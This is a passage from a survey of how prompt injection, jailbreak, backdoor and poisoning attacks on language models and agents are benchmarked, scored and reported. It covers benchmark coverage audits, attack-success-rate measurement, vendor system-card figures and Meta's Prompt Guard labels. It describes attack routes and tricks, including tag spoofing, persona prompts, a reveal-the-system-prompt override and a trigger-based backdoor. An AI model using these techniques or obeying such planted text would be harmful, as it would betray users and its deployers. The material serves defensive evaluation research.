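| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (InjecAgent, AgentDojo) | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (InjecAgent, AgentDojo) | 13 |
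| Disrupting a service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. If the two partly covered cells are not counted as covered, the share is 17%. Five of the 24 cells contain no categories, but leaving them out barely changes the 25% figure. One of those five, for stealing information by indirect injection, is among the six covered cells, so the share becomes five of 19, or 26%.

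The benchmarks cover 25% of the cells, but those six cells contain 409 of the 507 categories, or about 80%. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* prefers the lower figure because the number of categories reflects how much research there has been, not how dangerous the attacks are. Counting cells makes sense for someone planning defences, because each column needs a different defence. But it gives the single category for disrupting a service by obfuscation as much weight as the 125 categories for bypassing safety training by obfuscation. Neither figure estimates what share of the attacks on a real system the benchmarks include.

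Adding three jailbreak benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) filled no more cells. However, all six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may fill some of the gaps. For example, Zhang, Xin and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of attacks on retrieval systems includes attacks that make a system refuse to answer, which the grid's taxonomy counts as service disruption.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with their six classes, which describe how attackers construct the text. A template is the reusable wording around a request. They counted a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates belonged to that class.

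Researchers often test defences on four agent benchmarks that each cover only two to four of the six attack classes. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent cover only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover those and two others. None of the four has a template with scenario framing, such as a persona or a fictional situation. BrowseSafe, which tests browser agents, and PIArena, a general benchmark, each cover five classes. CyberSecEval and the templates from Greshake and colleagues cover all six.

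The 5% rule favours small benchmarks. AgentDyn has only 11 templates, so a single obfuscated one is enough for that class to count. PIArena has about 20 templates with scenario framing, but these are only 4% of its 495, so that class doesn't count. If a class needed at least five templates to count, PIArena would cover six classes instead of five, and AgentDojo would cover three instead of four.

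Chang and colleagues coded nine benchmarks of indirect injection on nine yes-or-no properties. Some properties concern the attacker's text, such as whether it takes effect only under a stated condition. Others concern the user's task or the system, such as whether the attack tries to change what the agent remembers. The researchers wanted to know which properties benchmarks test together, because one benchmark might test hidden attacks, and another might test attacks split across several documents, without either testing a hidden attack that is also split. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values:

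(9 × 8 ÷ 2) × 4 = 144

No benchmark tested 19 of these 144 combinations (13%). Each property has a less common value, such as hidden text instead of visible text. Benchmarks left 15 of the 36 combinations of two less common values untested (42%), compared with four of the other 108 (4%).

A developer who relies on a few general benchmarks would probably miss more than 13% of the 144 combinations. Chang and colleagues chose their nine benchmarks for variety and included several that focus on a rare property, such as StepJack, which splits attacks across several inputs. Each value of a property appears in 16 combinations, so removing the only benchmark that tested a value could create up to 16 more gaps. A combination also counted as tested if it had just one example.

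A benchmark's size did not reliably indicate its coverage. Chang and colleagues coded 208,095 attacks from an email competition as only four scenarios, because the scenario determined the attacker's goal and the intended effect.

### AgentDojo in all three audits

AgentDojo is the only benchmark in all three audits, and its coverage looks different in each.

| Audit | What the researchers counted in AgentDojo | Result |
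|---|---|---|
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | 629 test cases | 2 of 24 cells |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 36 templates | 4 of 6 classes |
| Chang and colleagues | 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal | Clear variety on at least two of nine properties, with one unknown |

All of AgentDojo's attacks are in one column of the grid because they arrive through outside data, and they fill two of that column's four cells. Any benchmark limited to indirect injection could fill at most those four cells, or 17% of the grid, however varied its attacks were.

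Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by wording rather than route, so the same attacks fall into four classes. One AgentDojo template puts a message inside a tag that makes it look like a notice to the model, and signs it with the user's name. In their scheme, the tag is structural spoofing and the signature is social engineering. A benchmark of indirect injections could cover all six classes.

Chang and colleagues mostly ignore such tricks and ask how the attack would affect the user's task. AgentDojo's attacks vary in whether they share the task's topic and whether they change the agent's actions or only the content of its messages and tool calls. The researchers marked one property as unknown because AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources the system trusts.

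The three audits point to different improvements to AgentDojo. According to the grid, it lacks attacks that disrupt a service. A designer using the construction classes would add personas and forced output formats, while one using Chang and colleagues' properties would add attacks that wait for a condition or change the agent's memory, which Chang and colleagues found mainly in specialized benchmarks. Any one of these additions could leave AgentDojo's coverage in the other two audits unchanged.

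### Why HarmBench shares no cell with the agent benchmarks

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* reports that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo have "zero overlapping cells", but its mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. Only HarmBench shares no cell with the others.

This result follows largely from two of the grid's rules. Under the first, an attack that succeeds when the model writes harmful text belongs in the row for bypassing safety training, and one that succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool, belongs in the row for hijacking systems. HarmBench tests for harmful text, so it belongs in the row for bypassing safety training. The second rule puts attacks planted in outside data in the indirect injection column. HarmBench has no such attacks, so it can't appear there. Either rule alone would have kept HarmBench separate from the agent benchmarks.

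The second rule also creates an apparent gap in the grid, where no benchmark fills the cell for persuading a model to misuse its tools. Yet Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering in 89% of AgentDojo's templates. If the grid recorded the route and the wording separately, AgentDojo would fill this cell too.

HarmBench would still be the only benchmark in its row. But an audit that used only the construction classes would probably find that HarmBench overlaps with AgentDojo, because one of HarmBench's methods uses persuasion techniques that Damianakis and Psounis would count as social engineering.

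The separation still reflects a real difference between the benchmarks, since HarmBench tests requests for harmful content and the others test planted instructions. A model could refuse every harmful request in HarmBench and then follow an instruction in an email to forward a user's files, so a developer of an email assistant needs both kinds of test. But the lack of overlap adds little to the benchmarks' descriptions, which already state this difference.

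The finding about service disruption depends less on the grid's category boundaries. None of the six benchmarks tests an attack meant to disrupt service, so that row would stay empty even after merging or splitting the technique columns.

### How one benchmark covers six classes or one

Agent-SafetyBench shows the effect of a definition more clearly than AgentDojo because only one decision changes. Damianakis and Psounis took 24 templates from Agent-SafetyBench. About 71% of these templates restrict the model's response, and 67% use scenario framing. The other four classes also pass the 5% threshold, so by this count the benchmark covers all six.

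But 20 of the 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training, including well-known persona prompts. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, an injection must override the instructions of an application or a user, so these 20 don't count as injections. The other four contain only instruction manipulation. Coverage therefore falls from six classes to one, although the texts, labels and threshold are the same.

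Someone using Li and Fung's much broader definition could keep all 24 templates and report full coverage. Both reports would be accurate, but a company choosing an agent could draw the wrong conclusion from the second report. An agent might resist the 20 jailbreaks because its model has good safety training, but still obey instructions planted in a web page.

The decision about what to call the persona prompts changes what the benchmark seems to cover, but a developer who runs the full benchmark still tests those prompts.

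It also makes little difference to the combined data. The 20 jailbreaks are 0.4% of the 4,663 templates, and removing them would lower the share with scenario framing from 13.6% to about 13.3%. Damianakis and Psounis left them in and noted that other researchers could drop them. But their definition of injection had already excluded benchmarks devoted to jailbreaks, so it helped determine which benchmarks they audited as well as how much each one covered.

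### Did taxonomies cause the gaps?

Taxonomies could narrow benchmarks if designers used them to choose attacks, or left out attacks that didn't fit a definition. There is little evidence that most designers chose attacks from a shared taxonomy. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that existing jailbreak benchmarks select attacks without a shared scheme. Prompt injection datasets have no standard categories either, and eight of the twenty that Damianakis and Psounis combined don't label techniques, though their designers may still have consulted a taxonomy.

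The taxonomies in the three audits can't have caused most of the gaps the audits found, because the taxonomies date from 2026 and many of the benchmarks are older. Earlier taxonomies could have influenced the benchmarks, but the evidence for this is weak. If designers had followed them, attacks that few taxonomies name should be rare in benchmarks. Yet structural spoofing, which most taxonomies have no category for, appears in 35% of the benchmark templates, second only to instruction manipulation. Obfuscation appears in only 5%, although it was already on HackAPrompt's list of techniques in 2023.

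Two classes are too few for a proper test, and Agent Security Bench supplies 43% of the templates. But the pattern remains when those templates are excluded, with structural spoofing in about 32% of the rest and obfuscation in about 9%.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) offer a possible sign that inconsistent definitions affect benchmark results. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, they catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks, which they say developed largely independently and with inconsistent threat models. They then ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree completely. The result was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings, so the benchmarks did not consistently rank the same models as safest.

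Different definitions may not explain why the rankings disagree. The four benchmarks covered three different risks, including harmful requests from users and indirect injection, and a model can handle one risk well and another badly.

### A benchmark built from a taxonomy

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is the clearest example of designers using a named taxonomy to choose attacks. The taxonomy sorts jailbreaks into eight broad categories and 17 narrower mechanisms. Maple and colleagues selected 12 published attacks, with at least one from each category. They assigned each attack to a single mechanism, so the benchmark can cover at most 12 of the 17. Outsiders can't check which mechanisms it covers, because MLCommons keeps the attacks secret to stop developers preparing for them.

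Here the taxonomy seems to have broadened the benchmark, since the designers had to find an attack for every category. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, they replaced that prompt with one from another attack in the same category. This kept every category in the benchmark, although it could change the share of prompts that use each mechanism.

But the taxonomy covers only single-message jailbreaks. A benchmark could include all 17 mechanisms without testing longer conversations, agents that use tools, or attempts to extract a system prompt. This benchmark excludes all three. Someone might conclude that the definition of a jailbreak had narrowed the benchmark's scope.

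The jailbreak benchmark's scope probably shaped the taxonomy, rather than the other way round. The benchmark grew out of an MLCommons safety benchmark that already tested one prompt and one response at a time, and its first version appeared before the designers added the taxonomy in the next stage of the project. Maple and colleagues also give practical reasons for excluding attacks over several turns or through images, since these attacks need other kinds of access, input and scoring.

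### Cost, scoring and reuse

Scoring and limited access to models explain some gaps in benchmarks better than definitions do, and renaming the categories wouldn't close those gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* describes an attack that makes a reasoning model generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still answer correctly. The company running the model pays for the extra computation, but a judge that looked only at the answer would count the attack as a failure. None of the six benchmarks in that audit measures token use, delay or cost. Many attacks on a model's internals require access to its weights, which a benchmark that only sends prompts doesn't have.

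Scoring can narrow a benchmark's coverage, as it did in the MLCommons benchmark. The taxonomy led the designers to include an attack based on framing and deception, but they left it out of the results because of a limitation in their automatic evaluator, so the published figures cover eleven attacks instead of twelve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what designers can and can't measure.

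Another likely cause is the work needed to build a test. Chang and colleagues note that designers can easily encode an existing attack without changing its goal or the user's task. But testing attacks that wait for a condition, change an agent's memory or arrive in several parts usually means changing the benchmark or the agent's environment. For example, an agent needs lasting memory before anyone can test an attack on that memory. The untested combinations mostly involve less common properties, many of which need this extra work.

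Few templates use obfuscation, even though it is easy to add and already had a name. Perhaps designers expected others to add encoded versions themselves, or copied older attacks that didn't use it.

There is good evidence that benchmarks copy attacks from one another. The template counts for Damianakis and Psounis' thirteen benchmarks add up to 5,222, but only 4,663 templates are distinct, so some must appear in more than one benchmark. Two datasets, TaskTracker and SEP, have the same percentages for five of the six classes and probably account for much of the overlap. Researchers who develop training-based defences also often reuse the attack types from Open-Prompt-Injection, which cover only two classes. A new benchmark that borrows its attacks from an older one will probably have the same gaps, whatever taxonomy its designers prefer.

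Some designers also choose data because they are easy to get. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark papers from major machine learning and language processing venues. In 27% of the benchmarks, the designers chose at least some of the material for convenience. Many benchmarks also had unclear or contested definitions of what they were measuring, so definitions may have affected what the benchmarks tested too. But the review covered machine learning benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show how common either problem is in tests of attacks.

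*Talk is (Not) Cheap* suggests that benchmark designers are drawn to the most visible kinds of attack, but it infers this from the pattern of coverage, without asking designers how they chose their attacks. The explanation is plausible, because attacks that bypass safety training account for 84% of the attack mentions it placed in the grid. Heavy research on jailbreaks could have produced both detailed jailbreak taxonomies and many jailbreak benchmarks, without either causing the other.

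### A gap between two definitions

The attack that definitions most plausibly helped keep out of benchmarks is a harmful request hidden in a web page. Jailbreak benchmarks usually put harmful requests directly in the prompt. Many injection benchmarks plant instructions in outside data, but those instructions have other goals, such as sending an email or stealing a file. Designers of both kinds of benchmark could therefore leave out harmful requests planted in outside data, and none of the six benchmarks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* includes them.

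Cost and the difficulty of scoring don't explain this gap well. A designer could put one of HarmBench's requests in a document, ask a model to summarize the document, and score the summary with HarmBench's existing judge.

But there are other possible explanations. Such an attack has to get past two defences, and *Talk is (Not) Cheap* points out that benchmarks usually test one mechanism at a time. Attackers may also have less reason to use it, because the harmful answer would usually go to a user who hadn't asked for it.

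TaskTracker, which was not among the six benchmarks, does plant harmful requests in data, so the gap isn't complete either. Damianakis and Psounis count these requests as injections because the planted text overrides the user's task.

Testing whether definitions caused this or any other gap would require comparing benchmarks whose designers used different taxonomies but had similar budgets, scoring tools and source material. Nobody has published such a comparison. Chang and colleagues changed the properties of 40 AgentDojo cases and measured how often the new attacks succeeded, but they call the differences "descriptive comparisons rather than isolated causal effects". The users' tasks, the attackers' goals and the tests for success could all change along with the labels.

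## Can attack success rates from different categories be compared?

Attack success rates from different categories rarely show which kind of attack a system resists better, because each category has its own test for success. For example, a jailbreak rate of 40% might mean that a model answered 40% of harmful requests at least once in 50 tries, while an injection rate of 20% might mean that an agent obeyed 20% of planted emails on the first try. Comparing rates for the same kind of attack can also mislead if the number of tries, the difficulty of the requests or the judge's mistakes differ.

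### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like a result from a clinical trial. Doctors would dismiss a comparison between 65% survival on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment if the trial had followed one group for two years and the other for three.

In a test of jailbreaks, the quantity that the rate estimates depends on three things:

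- **The success criterion**, s, is the rule for which responses count as a success.
- **The distribution of goals**, D, describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often.
- **The conditions** include how many tries attackers get and what they know about the model.

With one try per request, the quantity is the true success rate α:

α = Pr[s(L(x), x) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here L is the system, x is a harmful request, and s equals 1 if the system's response meets the criterion.

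Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. "Conceptual coherence" means that it makes sense to compare the two true rates. "Measurement validity" means that each reported rate accurately measures its true rate. A precise definition of success isn't enough, since counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a success would be precise but would reveal nothing about safety.

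The argument doesn't apply to tests that only look for new weaknesses. One working attack shows that a system is vulnerable, whatever the rate.

### One try or 392?

Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a version of Meta's Llama 2. They reported a success rate of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, which changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

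Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures measured different things. For each harmful request, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps improving a string of characters, but then got only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is:

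1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same request would therefore almost always count as a success in one test and almost never in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that tries 392 of the strings GCG produced during its search and counts a success if any worked.

They also reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the output more random.

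For example, suppose that under one setting, a model always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. The success rate is 20%, however many tries the attacker gets. Under a more random setting, the model might answer each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. The success rate for one try is still 20%, but with 49 tries per request, at least one would succeed on practically every request.

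Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but gave the plain requests only one. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, they reported success rates of 31% for the plain requests, 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries with highly random sampling, the success rate on the same model was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses.

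### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Two systems can face the same attacks, with the same number of tries, and still get misleading scores. With one try per request, the expected success rate is:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If a share α of all attacks succeed, the judge reports a success rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where the first term comes from successful attacks and the second from failed ones.

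Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured attack success rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The error rates in the table follow from those figures.

| System | TPR | FPR | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Expected ASR |
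|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Researchers who knew the judge's error rates could correct the scores by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But the researchers would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system, and jailbreak studies rarely report such checks.

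The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02 would give a measured rate of about 2.9%. Repeated tries make this worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those mistakes were independent and any flagged response counted as a success, 392 tries per request would produce a false success on 98% of requests.

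### Are the requests equally hard?

Chu and colleagues also compared 16 categories of forbidden request, with ten requests in each. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests weren't clearly harmful. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two wouldn't. The reported success rate of over 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence that the models broke the policy.

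Even with better requests, the categories wouldn't be comparable unless the requests were equally difficult. Otherwise, a category might have a higher success rate only because its requests were harder for the model to handle. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception for requests that represent what people ask a deployed system. The rates would then show which kind of misbehaviour is more common in use, though not which one the system is inherently more prone to.

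### What counts as success in each category?

Chouldechova and colleagues develop their argument using jailbreaks. The table applies it to the four categories of attack, which they do not do.

| Attack | What counts as success | What one attempt is | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A harmful answer | One harmful request, with one or more tries | The difficulty of the requests |
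| Prompt injection | An action the attacker wanted, or a changed task | An attacker's instruction paired with an application's or user's task | The agent's tools and permissions |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour with the trigger and normal behaviour without it | Prompts with and without the trigger | How the attacker planted the backdoor |
| Untargeted poisoning | Lower accuracy than a clean model's | A training run | How much data the attacker corrupted, and how large a loss counts |

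Attack categories can differ as much in how success is judged as in what counts as success. An injection test can often check an agent's log to see whether it sent a file, while a jailbreak test usually needs a person or a model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Suppose the true success rate is 10% for both attacks and the log check makes no mistakes. If the jailbreak judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones, the measured success rates will be 10% for injections and 18% for jailbreaks.

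A backdoor should be reported with two success rates, one with the trigger and one without, and both should count attempts in the same way. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the file-path trigger worked at least once in 32 tries, but their figure without a trigger, at most 0.06%, is a share of individual outputs. If tries were independent, 0.06% per output would become about 1.9% over 32 tries. Comparing 92.7% with 1.9% is fairer, and it still clearly shows that the backdoor depends on its trigger.

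Untargeted poisoning has no natural success rate. The error rate of 15–20% in Biggio and colleagues' experiment doesn't mean that 15–20% of attacks succeeded. Researchers could create a success rate by counting attacks that reduce accuracy by at least some threshold, but the rate would depend on the threshold they chose. If ten poisoned models lost 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, the success rate would be 60% with a threshold of five points and 30% with a threshold of eight.

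Some comparisons across categories could still work. A researcher could type 100 harmful requests into a chatbot, then plant the same requests in web pages that the chatbot summarizes. Each request would get one try, with the same success criterion in both tests. Any difference in success rates would then come mainly from how the requests reached the model, as long as the judge was equally accurate on answers and summaries. A company could also count how many real attacks of each kind ended with customer data leaving its system.

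### How relabelling changes the rates

Suppose 65 of the 200 attacks in a test set succeed. In one group of these 200 attacks, users override an application's rules, as in the cooking assistant example. These attacks count as jailbreaks if researchers sort by how an attack reaches the model, but as injections if they sort by which rule it breaks.

| Group | Attacks | Successes | Label by route | Label by the rule broken |
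|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests for harmful content | 50 | 5 | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| Users overriding an application's rules | 50 | 40 | Jailbreak | Injection |
| Instructions planted in emails | 100 | 20 | Injection | Injection |

Sorting the attacks by route gives a success rate of 45% (45 of 100) for jailbreaks and 20% (20 of 100) for injections. Sorting them by the rule broken gives 10% (5 of 50) for jailbreaks and 40% (60 of 150) for injections. The model now seems weaker against injections than jailbreaks, although its outputs are the same. The overall success rate is 32.5% in both cases.

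Relabelling can also make both rates fall. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful requests succeeded, along with 15 of the 50 overrides and 10 of the 100 planted instructions. Counting the overrides as injections would give 80% for jailbreaks and about 17% for injections. If the developer then reclassified the overrides as jailbreaks, the rates would be 55% and 10%. A reader who saw only these rates might think the model had improved against both kinds of attack. Both rates fall whenever the relabelled attacks succeed more often than the category they leave and less often than the category they join.

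### Recording a result in five parts

Readers could recalculate the rates under either definition if the developer published every attack and its result. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, propose a record that would help with this. They describe each result as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩:

- M is the model.
- A is the attack.
- D is the defence, if there is one.
- S is the set of test requests.
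- J is the judge.

Each part includes its settings, such as the number of tries or the judge's instructions. Hong and colleagues published 166,200 outputs from jailbreak tests in this form, with an identifier for each request so that others can match results. A similar record for injections would also need to include the user's task and the agent's tools.

An attack's success rate can depend on its settings. In their tests of ABJAttack, which uses a helper model to write part of the jailbreak, changing only the helper raised the success rate against one target from 27% to 61%.

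The judge's settings made an even larger difference. The judge from HarmBench compares a response with a description of the harmful behaviour. Hong and colleagues ran it twice on the same saved responses to ABJAttack. It marked 3–18% of responses as harmful, depending on the helper, when the description was the original harmful request, and 83–94% when the description was the full text of the attack. A different judge, which was given only the responses, marked 27–61%. Hong and colleagues haven't yet compared these decisions with human ones, so it isn't clear which are most accurate.

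A category's average success rate also depends on which attacks are in it. On models that attackers could reach only through their public interface, attacks that disguise the request seemed to average 2.3 percentage points higher than other groups. With one method, CodeChameleon, removed, they averaged 1.7 points lower.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean a model is safe, either. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but only 25% of requests rewritten as jailbreaks, on average. Hong and colleagues found that models sometimes couldn't understand the rewritten request.

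They consider two results directly comparable only if all five parts match. Taken literally, this rule would prevent comparing two models, but in practice they vary one part and hold the rest fixed. A jailbreak test and an injection test usually differ in at least the attack, the test requests and the judge, so their rates would not be directly comparable under this rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair comparison. A test of toxic speech in Canada would need different versions in English and French. An identical benchmark would be unfair if one developer had trained its model on the questions.

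### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their rates

Developers publish many attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists both jailbreaks and prompt injection under "Robustness". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, from November 2026, has sections on jailbreak robustness among its safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts prompt injection under "agentic safety" and covers harmful requests separately.

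OpenAI uses "prompt injection" in more than one way. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as instructions placed in external content, but the company also publishes results for direct injections, which this description excludes. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI combined equally large sets of both, the score would be 98.56%. Under the narrower definition, which counts only indirect injections, the same model would score 97.13%.

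The published figures also measure different things, and a high number is good in some cases and bad in others.

| Developer and model | Attack | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 97.13% | Resistance to attacks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for help with cyberattacks | 91.5% | Requests refused |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | 17.8% | Success in one attempt |
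| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection | 78.6% | Success within 200 attempts |

OpenAI compares the refusal rate with 59% for an earlier model. A model can answer without refusing and still give nothing harmful, so the 8.5% of jailbreaks that weren't refused didn't necessarily all succeed. In its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI instead checked whether responses to jailbreaks were "not_unsafe" under its policies, so a harmless answer would pass.

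For that card, the company also removed test examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but it changes the rate. If a model failed on 10 of 200 examples, removing 100 that it passed would double its failure rate from 5% to 10%. One version of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

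OpenAI also uses a jailbreak measure called "goodness@0.1", which is the model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each request. If a model resisted 90 of 100 techniques on every request and the other ten always worked, the average attack success rate would be 10%, but the model's goodness@0.1 would be zero.

The injection figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card, are from tests without extra safeguards. In those tests, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts. It was 78.6% after 200, so some attacks were probably much harder than others, or repeated attempts tended to fail in the same way.

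Results from an outside benchmark are easier to compare across models. Anthropic's cards include results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt against that model, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Trends are harder to follow when the tests change. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 partly with a new injection benchmark, so readers can't directly compare the new scores with those in older cards.

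Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. So a company that builds on the model with a different system prompt may see a different attack success rate.

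## Do defence claims reach further than the attacks tested?

Some defence claims cover more than the attacks tested. A developer may describe a detector as catching prompt injections and jailbreaks when it looks only for explicit attempts to override instructions. A defence that stops every attack in a benchmark may fail when researchers change what the attacks try to do. Unclear definitions contribute to the first problem, but the second would remain even if everyone used the same definitions, because no test includes every attack.

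### How a definition becomes a label

A detector is trained on labelled examples, so the definitions of the labels determine what it learns to flag. Meta changed the labels between the two versions of Prompt Guard, a small classifier that screens text before it reaches a language model.

The first version of Prompt Guard, from 2024, has three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. Meta's model card for it, *Prompt Guard 86M*, begins with definitions close to Willison's, but Meta defines the labels by how a text is worded. "Injection" covers commands that seem out of place and instructions addressed to a language model. "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example of a jailbreak is a request to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt, which Damianakis and Psounis would call an injection.

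Meta used two labels because developers usually want to give users some freedom. Developers could check users' messages only for jailbreaks, and check web pages and other outside content for both jailbreaks and injections. The detector was supposed to label an injected text a jailbreak if it also used a jailbreaking technique, so a developer who counted the "injection" labels would miss some injections.

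The second version, from April 2025, has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta explains in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that it dropped the injection label because the aim of detecting any text that might cause "unintentional instruction-following" had proved "too broad to be useful". A text now counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work.

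| Text | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks the model to ignore its instructions and reveal the system prompt | Jailbreak | Malicious |
| A web page asks the model to recommend one product above all others | Injection | Benign |
| A tool's output tells the model to send the user to a certain website to reset a password | Injection or jailbreak (combined score 0.97) | Benign |
| A user asks for dangerous instructions without using any trick | Benign | Benign |

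The first three labels for version 1 come from Meta's examples. The others follow from Meta's definitions, and the detectors might behave differently in practice.

Meta's reason for the change makes sense, because Prompt Guard receives only a piece of text, while whether an instruction is out of place depends on what the user asked for. The sample code for version 1 describes its combined score as the probability that a text contains any embedded instructions, "malicious or benign", so false alarms on harmless instructions followed from the definition.

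Meta still describes version 2 as detecting both prompt injections and jailbreaks, which is broader than its definition of "malicious". The EchoLeak email, for example, contained no explicit attempt to override anything, so it would fall outside that definition.

The new label also has more than one name. Sample code in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* prints the result as a "Jailbreak Score", while Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes the malicious class as "a prompt-injection or jailbreak attempt". Two developers could therefore run the same detector on the same texts and report that they tested for different kinds of attack.

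Meta's own results have this problem. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the larger version 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks in a private set of direct jailbreaks in English, while version 1 caught 21.2%. Meta credits the gain to a new training objective, so the gain isn't evidence that the new labels are better.

Meta also tested the detectors on AgentDojo, whose attacks are all indirect injections. With settings that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, version 2 scored 81.2% on what Meta calls "APR", presumably the attack prevention rate. Version 1 scored 67.6%, and detectors from three other developers scored between 12.9% and 22.2%. Meta's summary of these results refers to "high-precision jailbreak detection", although AgentDojo mostly tests defences against injections rather than jailbreaks.

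### Detectors on unfamiliar attacks and harmless text

Other developers classify attacks differently. Stepanov and Smechov's broad jailbreak task has separate labels for injections that arrive through web pages, emails, calendars and other routes, and a developer could use these labels to recover the distinction. Another detector, *prompt guard oss small*, has only the labels "jailbreak" and "benign".

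Combining the two attacks would do little harm if a detector that caught one also caught the other. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, provide some evidence on this. They treated harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections as one "adversarial" class and trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets. They then tested the detectors on three unfamiliar sets:

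- 384 harmful requests from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions
- 339 injections and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a dataset of harmless text with suspicious wording, such as the word "ignore"
- 1,993 injections and 1,993 harmless prompts from a general injection benchmark

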